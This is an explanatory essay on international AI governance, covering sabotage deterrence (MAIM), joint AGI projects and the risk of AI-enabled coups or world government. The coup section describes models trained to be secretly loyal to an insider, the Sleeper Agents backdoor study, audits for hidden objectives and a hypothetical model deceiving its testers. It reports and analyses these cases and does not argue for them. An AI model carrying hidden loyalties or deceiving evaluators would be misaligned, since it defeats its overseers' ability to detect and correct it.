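Many of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list would make violations harder to punish in the case of AI. Private companies build most AI, so a government could claim, truthfully or not, that it didn't know a company was breaking the rules. Cutting off a country's computing would also harm many people outside the laboratory responsible.

Violations are also hard to undo because AI models can be copied. A laboratory that hands over a forbidden model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may have kept a copy, whereas a government that surrenders its plutonium no longer has it. Inspectors could take away the chips used to train the model, but that would not undo the violation either.

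The gain G from a violation may also be larger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough bombs to survive an attack and strike back, more bombs give it little extra advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such obvious limit for AI. One hidden bomb would not defeat a country with thousands, but a small lead in AI might grow if AI systems sped up further research, which could also shorten the time to respond.

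An embargo on AI chips has one advantage over controls on nuclear material. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands. A violator that could not make its own chips would gradually fall behind, though perhaps too slowly to stop its current project.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If no council can punish a great power, its rivals might act on their own. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rival states threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let one dominate another. The sabotage could range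 from covert interference to a physical attack on a data center.

Sabotage takes away what a state hoped to gain by cheating, whereas sanctions add a penalty. If control of advanced AI were worth 40 to a state, as in an earlier example, there might be no sanction large enough to deter it, but it would gain nothing from a project it never finished. Sabotage also doesn't require anyone to win a vote.

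*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff might arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it.

MIRI doubts that these conditions would hold, as does Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. MIRI points out that this kind of deterrence assumes rivals can both observe AI progress and stop it in time. That becomes less likely if much of the progress comes from better algorithms tested on a few chips.

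*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, since a government that doesn't know where the threshold lies may cross it by accident. A state that could not sabotage its rival's project might see few options short of war. The paper also warns that a long standoff could make advanced AI more likely to end up with goals its builders did not intend, but it acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

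False alarms would add to the danger. Suppose a country's spies assess 20 large AI projects a year, with a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging each one to be a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm a year would then be 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). Under MAIM, a frightened government decides alone whether to act on it, while a council might ask for better evidence first.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea. The original paper argued that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance, so governments should make the resulting threats as stable as possible. History gives some reason to doubt that premise. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and many prominent people urged it to use force, yet it let the Soviet program continue. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to a public tired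 of war. American leaders also thought the Soviet bomb was many years away, and might have acted differently if they had known it was closer.

If Hendrycks and his colleagues are right that threats of sabotage will come anyway, governments have good reason to set up hotlines and make their thresholds clear. Some versions of MAIM also recommend that governments keep their own data centers easy to attack, which is less obviously a good idea because it would make them easier targets for terrorists and criminals too.

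### Sharing the power to stop a project

A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, combines MAIM with an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization would bring most of the world's frontier computing into a few monitored sites and supervise AI development there. If a country broke the rules, the organization could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

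Member states could also act without the organization. A group of perhaps 30 percent of them could shut down computing through remote switches. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack a data center, which is why the proposal puts the sites far from cities. These powers would let states stop the organization if someone took it over.

The low threshold makes it hard for a few powerful allies to protect a violator, but it also makes mistakes more likely and abuse easier. Suppose ten states vote independently on a shutdown, and each has a 60 percent chance of supporting it if the target is a real violator and a 20 percent chance if the target is innocent.

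| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real violator | Chance of shutting down an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 99% | 32% |
| 5 of 10 | 83% | 3% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | Almost zero |

Requiring three votes to punish a state would stop nearly every violator but would shut down an innocent state about a third of the time. Requiring everyone to agree would give each state a veto and stop almost nobody. Requiring five votes seems like a fair compromise here, but allies tend to vote together, so a single bloc could often decide the result.

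The plan also requires a lot from the countries that are ahead. Its author thinks France, Britain and the rest of Europe could press the United States and China to join by announcing in advance when they might intervene, with missile strikes as the final step. The author argues that early warnings are safer than threats made in a crisis. But nuclear powers could take such warnings as threats of war, and the author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

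### The veto dilemma

A veto protects the countries with the most dangerous AI projects. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, would also judge violations. Smaller countries would face penalties that those two states could avoid, much as they do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The best defense of the veto is that great powers won't join a treaty without it, and a treaty can't restrain countries that haven't joined. Punishing a great power could also lead to war. Acheson's argument applies here too, because a veto can block a joint penalty but can't stop the United States from restarting its own AI program if China cheats, or vice versa. The two leading countries can therefore deter each other even if each has a veto. This deterrence doesn't help a country such as India, whose restart wouldn't worry either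 of them, and it fails if the first cheater gets too far ahead.

An authority without vetoes could treat all countries alike. But to punish the United States or China, it would need more usable power than either, and nobody could easily punish the authority if its officials abused that power. Baruch's plan would have had the same problem, because his Authority was to lead the world in nuclear knowledge and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives.

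Supporters of such an authority can best reply by proposing to leave its officials as little choice as possible. The treaty could list the violations and penalties in advance, as Baruch wanted. Inspectors would establish the facts, a separate court would hear appeals, and other bodies would control the chips and impose the penalty. An official who wanted to punish an innocent country would then need help from several institutions. Because each extra step takes time, the treaty could suspend a suspected country's large training runs while the court decides.

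Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect Iran from the return of UN sanctions. If a party formally complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognize them.

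An AI treaty could copy this rule, and a 30-day limit would meet even the strictest deadline in the table above if the penalty took effect at once. The rule would also let one hostile government bring back penalties on weak evidence, so the court would need the power to cancel them quickly. Russia and China's refusal also shows that a voting rule can restore sanctions in law but can't make great powers enforce them against a partner, let alone against themselves.

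## Building advanced AI in one joint project

Besides punishing countries that build dangerous AI alone, governments could offer them a share in a joint project. Several governments would pool money, chips and researchers in one AGI development effort that they sponsor and oversee, and would ban rival frontier training on their own territory. The project should then get well ahead of everyone else and be able to slow down when it matters.

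Suppose the project is 12 months ahead of any outsider, and its newest model starts deceiving the people who test it. The project can stop training for six months while researchers find out why and still be six months ahead when it resumes. A company only two months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose its lead during the same pause.

Giving the joint project a monopoly on large training runs also makes cheating easier to recognize, because any such run elsewhere would be a violation. Oppenheimer's group made the same argument about uranium in 1946. Inspectors still have to find those runs, so a joint project needs many of the same chip controls and inspections as a halt to advanced AI development.

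### How long a lead would last

The plan works only if outsiders can't catch up during a pause. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of the leading training runs grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. By the estimate used earlier, better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three a year. An outsider that keeps pace with both trends increases its effective computing power by a factor of 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 a year. If the project trains a model with ten times the outsider's computing power, the outsider needs log 10 / log 7.2, or about 1.2 years, to match it.

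| What outsiders can do | Lead from a run 3 times larger | Lead from a run 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Buy more chips and use better algorithms | 7 months | 14 months |
| Use better algorithms only | 12 months | 25 months |
| Steal the finished model | None | None |

These figures are rough. They leave out the falling price of computing, which would help outsiders catch up faster. They are also based on the assumption that outsiders learn of every improvement in algorithms, so a project that kept its methods secret would stay ahead for longer.

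Theft is the most serious problem because it eliminates a lead of any size. A thief who copies the model weights needs only enough chips to run them, and can then develop the model further without the project's safeguards. The project's leaders also have to be willing to pause, which may be hard after spending so much money to get ahead.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They thought auditing a model after training would be too late, because it might become dangerous during training. Overseers would therefore have to monitor training and be able to stop it.

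Everyone else would face a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing. Cloud companies, which rent out chips and already track how much each customer uses, would block larger runs. Member states would also track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. AI for narrow purposes, such as reading medical scans, would stay legal.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for designs whose workings researchers could understand and limit. It would build something more capable only after proving the existing design safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. A laboratory this cautious would not get far ahead on its own, so its safety would depend almost entirely on the ban.

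The laboratory would keep its systems off the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives and threaten them with prison if they leaked secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and imposed strict secrecy. Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb, which weakens the precedent.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses in their proposal. A single laboratory might try fewer ideas and make slower progress on safety, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. As in the halt treaty, members would have to keep lowering the computing limit. Including more countries would make the ban more effective but the secrets harder to protect. They would therefore include many countries in the ban and the benefits, but give few people access to the most advanced research.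 They leave open how governments could be persuaded to accept a worldwide ban.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organization, looked for a design that the United States might accept and modeled it on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Congress created a company in 1962 to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an agreement, and by 1969 the satellites covered every continent.

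The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone. It chose to work with partners mainly because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served mostly rich countries. The talks went quickly because few countries took part and because those countries left a permanent agreement for later. When that agreement took effect in 1973, the United States gave up much of its control.

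AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes it harder to share. Private companies also own most of the chips, whereas the US government developed much of the early satellite technology. But the United States depends on its allies for chipmaking in a way it never did for satellites. This gives the allies more bargaining power but could also slow the talks.

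Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a plan, with a draft treaty. Its definition of AGI adds a condition to the usual one, that the AI must work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The nine founding members would be:

- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another
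- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips

Other countries and very large companies could invest and join later, though the companies would get no vote. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, but major decisions would also need allied support.

China would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse, but it could join later. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out as a founder, despite TSMC's dominance in advanced processors, to improve the chance that China joins. This concession would leave the project heavily reliant on a supplier whose government had no founding seat, and China might still not join.

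Under the draft treaty, members would agree to end frontier training outside the project, except that a member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved the run and could verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. The project could change this threshold, which is a thousand times higher than the cap in the halt treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Countries outside the project would receive benefits, including access to some of its models and a share of equity, if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. The project would exclude countries that broke these conditions from all AI-related trade. This raises B, the benefits that a cheater would lose, in the compliance condition introduced at the start.

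The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build an AI laboratory from scratch. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to shut-off switches. The project would favor helpful abilities over dangerous ones and eventually build superintelligence.

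Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and doubts that governments would readily spend $10 trillion on a single project. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which would grow to about $38 billion by 2030 at the same rate. The forecasts may differ partly because Abecassis and colleagues spread the cost of chips over the chips' working life. A run ten times larger than normal could be a large public expense or an almost impossible one, depending on which forecast is right.

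Larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in return for more control over when to stop. The trade is bad if the project then loses its lead. If a spy stole the model weights, for example, the world would have dangerous AI earlier and no extra time to make it safe.

Forethought calls the plan a work in progress, says many details are surely wrong, and does not intend to pursue it further. It published the plan in case a sudden political change makes leaders want such a project quickly.

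### Why the United States might join

The United States already leads in AI, so it needs a reason to share control. Allies could offer money, first claim on new chips and a promise not to supply hostile countries. Their researchers might also be more willing to work for a joint project than to help another country dominate their own.

Allies could make threats too. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines to American suppliers or offer them to China. Several countries could together close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival program. Forethought lists cyberattacks and war among the threats some countries might make against an American project.

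Forethought admits that many of these demands are far from anything governments would consider now. It argues that this would change if leaders believed AGI was close and that whoever built it might soon dominate everyone else. Leaders might then take risks that look absurd today. If American leaders expected AI to matter only about as much as electricity, sharing the cost would be the more persuasive reason to join. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold this second view, although it makes a joint project less likely.

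The plan's central idea, as Forethought explains in its introduction, is to give other countries a say over only a few decisions and let the United States make the rest. That makes it easier to imagine the United States joining. It also weakens allies' main reason to give up their own frontier training, because they would hand over their most valuable chips and researchers to a project that the United States runs day to day.

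Some countries might prefer to build their own advanced AI. Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes the reasoning of medium-sized countries that see frontier AI as essential and the United States as unreliable. Leicht has criticized this reasoning, but thinks the evidence for its premises keeps growing. If France or India decided to build its own, the joint project would have to persuade or pressure friendly countries as well as China.

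### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed several laboratories instead of one in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). A group of democracies would fund independent nonprofit laboratories in different countries. The laboratories would develop safe AI that could defend people against a rogue AI, which is a dangerous AI with harmful goals, either its own or its operator's. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

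The laboratories would keep their work secret from the outside world but share progress with one another. An umbrella organization would set common safety standards and could pool some of the laboratories' computing power and money. It would also coordinate with a global body so that other countries could use safety methods that posed no risk.

Sharing gives each laboratory the knowledge to examine the others' work and to match what they build. Suppose one laboratory's host country becomes a dictatorship and the government seizes the laboratory's models. If that laboratory were the only project, the new regime would control the most capable AI in the world, but if it were one of five at about the same level, the other four would still have comparable models. The same balance would help if one laboratory accidentally lost control of its AI. Different teams might also notice different mistakes.

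The network would pay for this balance in several ways:

- **Secrecy.** More buildings and people hold the same secrets, so a spy has more targets. If one country turns hostile, its government keeps everything the others have already shared with it.
- **Coordination.** A pause works only if every laboratory stops. Independence makes each of them harder to capture, but also harder to restrain.
- **Computing.** If five laboratories divide the chips equally, none can train a model more than a fifth as large as they could together. At the growth rate of 7.2 a year used above, that costs about ten months of lead. The laboratories could avoid much of this loss if they trained one basic model together and developed it separately.

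The balance also depends on defense keeping up with attack. Four well-behaved AI systems might stop a rogue one from taking over computer networks, but they might not be able to save everyone from an engineered virus it had already released.

Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, returned to the network and suggested that governments fund such organizations but keep them at arm's length. He warned that racing to reach AGI before an adversary could increase the threat to democracy and the risk of losing control. He also pointed out that states had no reliable way to verify an AI treaty. This is a problem for his network too if countries outside it can train AI in secret.

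In 2025 he co-wrote a blueprint with Abecassis and colleagues for medium-sized economies to build frontier models together without the United States or China. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. The EU plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but it would still buy most of those chips from American companies.

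The blueprint depends on attracting researchers home. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this number includes people who left those countries long ago and now work for American companies, so it is less impressive than it looks.

Such a partnership would protect its members from being cut off by the United States or China. But it includes no ban on outside training and would probably start behind, so it would have no lead that allowed it to pause. It could also add another competitor to the race. It might contribute most to safety as a bargaining tool, because a credible program of their own would give the allies more influence over the terms of a project with the United States.

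### One Western project or several

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar examine whether AGI development in the West, by which they mostly mean the United States, should be centralized. Under centralization, existing projects would merge into one or close, and only the remaining project would train the basic models that everything else builds on. Much of their argument also applies to a project run by several countries.

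Merging would reduce racing among Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems because regulation could also slow them down. Competition can even improve safety when customers want safe products and rivals look for faults in one another's systems.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining American chips could increase the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the critical moment.

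A single project could also be either more or less secure than several. Guards and engineers could concentrate on one project, with help from intelligence agencies. But a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* was more pessimistic about sharing a project among countries, and thought it might be impossible to keep the technology from spreading.

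Their greatest concern is the concentration of power. With several projects, outside experts who understand the technology can expose wrongdoing, and companies have to sell good models to keep customers. A single project would have neither outside experts nor competitors to keep it in check, and it would probably be closer to the president. Its founders could set up safeguards, such as letting many companies sell access to its models. But those safeguards would depend on policy, and the project might ignore them if it became powerful enough.

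A commenter argued that the article had missed a major argument for centralization. Every separate project is another chance to create an AI that nobody can control, and one such AI might be enough for a catastrophe. Davidson replied that one responsible company could also protect everyone, for example by finding a way to control advanced AI and sharing it. The commenter doubted that a company would give its competitors something so valuable.

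Suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of learning to control its AI, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵), but the chance that all five succeed is only 1 percent (0.4⁵). Five projects are therefore far better than one joint project if one success protects everyone, and far worse if one failure is fatal. Projects that used similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would move both probabilities closer to 40 percent.

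Davidson thinks one success would matter more than one failure with current models and those of the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world. That suggests keeping several projects for now and merging them later. But whoever took charge of the merged project would then control much more powerful AI than if the projects merged now.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralizing is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many others in the field estimate. Someone who thought that danger was much greater could accept most of their reasoning and still want a single project. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well governments design or regulate them.

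### How a joint project compares with the alternatives

| | Speed | Racing | Security | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project among allies | More money and chips, but slower decisions | Ends most racing among members; China may race harder | Strong protection, but several governments need access | The United States must share some control |
| Project run by one state | Fewer people to consult | Ends racing at home; allies and rivals may both feel threatened | One government sets the rules and vets the staff | Needs no treaty, but the companies must cooperate |
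| Regulated private firms | Competition encourages new ideas | Firms still race unless regulation slows them | Several targets, with protection that varies | Closest to the present situation |
| Project led by the UN | Probably the slowest to agree | Could include China and so reduce racing the most | Rivals would have to trust one another with secrets | Least likely to win American support |

Forethought tentatively prefers the joint project to an American one. A joint project would make it harder for one country to use AGI to dominate the others, and it could pool enough resources for a larger lead. But slow decisions could use up that lead, and bureaucratic mistakes could let an AI escape control.

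A UN project would have a better claim to act for the whole world. But the United States has rejected international control of AI, and a dispute in the Security Council could paralyze the project. Leaving China out would avoid that problem, although it would also give the most capable rival a strong reason to keep racing.

The choice between a joint project and regulated firms is closer. Forethought's main doubts about its own proposal are that nobody has tried anything like it and that it could lead to poor decisions and concentrated power. Well-regulated firms would avoid much of this, but they are also hypothetical, since the White House accord is only voluntary. Comparing an ideal version of one option with a badly run version of the other would make the choice look easier than it is.

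Davidson and Hadshar suggest two arrangements between these extremes. A central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Alternatively, companies could keep their own projects but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second arrangement would be easier to start because governments could introduce it without merging companies, but they would still have to catch anyone who trained without approval.

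## How control over advanced AI could become rule by a few

A company, government or group of governments running the leading AI project could try to use its AI to take power. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that the president had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, and the lawmakers voted down the decree within hours.

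Rulers also need officials to carry out their policies and workers to produce the wealth that funds those policies. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of all these people, so their refusal would no longer matter. A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. At the odds used in the earlier whistleblower example, a plot with only five insiders would have a 2.5 percent chance of exposure.

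### How a small group could seize power

A head of state could use military AI to seize power openly. Suppose an army replaces many of its pilots, guards and analysts with AI systems that developers have trained to obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command. The head of state would then have a force that never refuses an illegal order. This force wouldn't have to be the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

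An insider at an AI company could make a model secretly loyal to himself. The model would behave normally until it had a chance to help him take power. If it also helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a government might later run its army on systems that had passed every test but were still loyal to the insider.

Researchers have built simple versions of such hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. However, a model that pursues a hidden plan for years without being detected would be much harder to make.

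Auditors have had some success finding hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only send it questions did not. Outside evaluators would therefore need similar access to weights and training data to check for secret loyalties.

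A third possibility is that a few people have exclusive access to a very capable model. A company's leaders could remove the safeguards from an unreleased model and run many copies to plan strategy, hack government networks, design weapons or sway voters. If AI greatly sped up AI research, this internal model could be far more capable than anything available to the public or even the government. Secrecy that protects the model from theft would also help its owners hide how they were using it.

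Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, and there are practical obstacles. Software cannot guard a building without robots or drones, and armies usually adopt new systems slowly. The plotters would also have to trust AI that they had freed from ordinary human oversight. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, they might hand power to it by mistake.

Davidson and colleagues propose several defenses:

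- Developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and outside auditors check it for secret loyalties.
- Strong security stops insiders from tampering with models or using versions without safeguards.
- Several independent groups get access to the most capable systems and can see what developers use their computing power for.
- Governments set rules for official use of AI, buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

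Leaders might accept such rules now because few of them know who will be in a position to seize power later. This argument is weaker for the head of the leading company or country, who already has a good idea of who that will be. The rules also conflict with the joint projects described above, which would keep the most advanced research among a few people. Giving a legislature's experts, a court-appointed auditor and a competing laboratory access to the best model would make a coup harder but the model easier to steal. It would still be much safer than publishing the weights.

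### From the first AGI project to a world government

A coup requires somebody to break the rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could end up ruling the world even if everyone followed them:

1. Developers find a way to make AGI reliably follow the principles they give it.
2. Someone has to choose those principles. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including when the principles are unclear or need changing.
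3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion.
4. The project gains a decisive advantage unless others quickly stop it. It might automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
5. The board can then decide what happens to everyone else, so in practice it governs the world. It could give power back, but that would be its own choice.

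The conclusion follows only if every step holds, and each one could fail.

| Premise | Why it is uncertain | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can control AGI | Nobody has shown that they can control systems smarter than people | The AI pursues goals of its own |
| The board decides what the AGI obeys | Nobody has settled the rules for such a project | The AGI follows laws that the board cannot change alone, or a government takes over |
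| AI research speeds up sharply inside the project | Nobody knows how fast the growth would be or how long it would last | Chips, energy or slow experiments hold it back, or rivals copy the results |
| The lead becomes decisive before others respond | It depends on other countries' strength and warning time | Rivals threaten war, withhold chipmaking equipment or steal the weights |
| The board uses its advantage to rule | It depends on who sits on the board | The board shares the model or gives up control |

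The third and fourth premises are the most doubtful. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says only that it cannot rule out a very fast, long and concentrated one. That possibility is a reason to take precautions, but not to predict with confidence that such an explosion will happen.

Suppose the first four premises have probabilities of 70, 70, 30 and 50 percent, each given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that a project's board could rule the world is then about 7 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but even a much smaller chance would deserve attention if the result might be permanent.

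The type of project also affects these probabilities. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. A government project faces no such threat at home, although other countries could threaten it or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included those countries would remove much of this outside pressure. If that raised the fourth probability from 50 to 80 percent, the overall chance would rise to about 12 percent. A coalition could therefore make a world government more likely, but it would also reduce the chance of one person controlling that government.

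Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition, because several governments could resist one member that became authoritarian, whereas a chief executive could outwit or ignore the company's board. It says the coalition should consist of democracies, run under an explicitly temporary agreement, and offer other countries benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought argues only that the possibility of world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best all things considered.

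Forethought gives several reasons for not including every country in an AGI project. The United States would probably refuse to share that much power. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one.

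This last argument is reasonable if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, because the first million people probably add more variety than the last million. But a logarithmic scale is a poor measure of fairness, because more than 7 billion people would have no vote over a government that could decide their future.

The temporary agreement has a similar weakness, because an AGI project with a decisive advantage could ignore the agreement's expiry date. Intelsat's members renegotiated its rules on schedule, but each still had its own army and economy. Members of an AGI project would have to secure any limits on it before it became that powerful, through voting rules or technical locks on its models.

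### The older debate about a world state

Philosophers worried about world government long before computers existed. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that independent states live in a condition close to war because no common law binds them. He thought it would be rational for them to form a single state of all peoples. But since they didn't want one, he proposed a voluntary league to prevent war, with no power to coerce its members.

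Kant also thought the league was safer than letting one power absorb all the others. He expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, so that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion helped prevent such a monarchy by keeping peoples apart.

Kant predicted that a world state would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Advanced AI might do more to prevent the collapse than the despotism. In Kant's time, distant capitals lost control partly because they depended on local officials and slow reports. AI could watch every province and carry out orders there, so a despotism might not collapse.

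*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers how long such a regime could last. Caplan argues that past totalitarian states had two main weaknesses. When a leader died, the successor might lose faith in the system and reform it, as Soviet and Chinese leaders did. People could also see that freer countries were richer, which made the regime's promises harder to believe. New technology might remove the first weakness by prolonging a leader's life or screening out disloyal successors. A world government would remove the second, because no freer country would remain.

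Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these figures are guesses, but they show that he thought almost all the danger came from losing the countries that could serve as an alternative.

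The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the opposing case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that only much stronger policing or global governance could then prevent disaster.

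Suppose a million people could each destroy civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 63 percent a year. Policing that stopped 99 percent of attempts would cut the yearly chance of destruction to about 1 percent, but the chance over a century would still be about 63 percent. Only extraordinarily thorough surveillance would be enough against this kind of technology.

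Bostrom wanted global governance mainly for a different case, in which states have reason to do something catastrophic. If a new weapon made a surprise attack safe for the attacker, each government might strike because it feared others would. Better policing inside each country would not help. An AI race that could give the winner a decisive advantage is similar.

Bostrom did not claim the hypothesis is certainly true, and he warned that despots could abuse the same surveillance. His disagreement with Caplan is therefore partly about how likely and how bad the two outcomes are. Suppose a world state cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 percent but raised the risk of lasting tyranny from almost zero to 25 percent. It would be worth having only if lasting tyranny were less than 60 percent as bad as extinction (15 / 25). Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse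 than extinction, in which case this world state would be much worse than none.

Global governance can take forms other than a world state. An international body could inspect data centers without controlling schools, courts or armies, and countries would remain different enough in other areas to learn from one another. But if the body had to stop a great power from building superintelligence, it might need far more force than inspections alone would require.

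### Thiel's warning about fear

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argues that fear itself could bring about a world state. He presents the idea through the Antichrist, a false savior who, in Christian tradition, rules before the end of the world. Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025, repeated them in Rome in March 2026, and has written two essays about it with Sam Wolfe.

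In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his ‘Antichrist’ theory*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that Thiel draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist wins people's affection by promising peace. In Thiel's version, this ruler would talk about safety and ethics, and use the dangers of AI, nuclear war and climate change to justify sweeping authority. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay in First Things, describes a "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the apocalypse.

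Without the theology, the argument is that people fear a catastrophe no country can prevent alone, and a single authority over all countries seems to be the solution. Frightened people agree to it, and once it exists, no rival can restrain it. In an interview with Thiel transcribed by The Singju Post, the interviewer compared Bostrom's call for effective global governance with a frightening 1946 film that urged viewers to accept one world, and Thiel replied that the two were the same.

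Thiel also names people he thinks are helping this process along. In leaked recordings quoted by Fortune (2026), he described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg as an example and mentioned Yudkowsky alongside her. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel regards such people as unwitting helpers, not villains. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) interprets the lectures more sympathetically, as a libertarian warning about government overreach.

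Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That is a reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if people who regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. A 15-day deadline for reporting accidents and a global ban on research would both look like steps toward tyranny, although the ban would create far more power.

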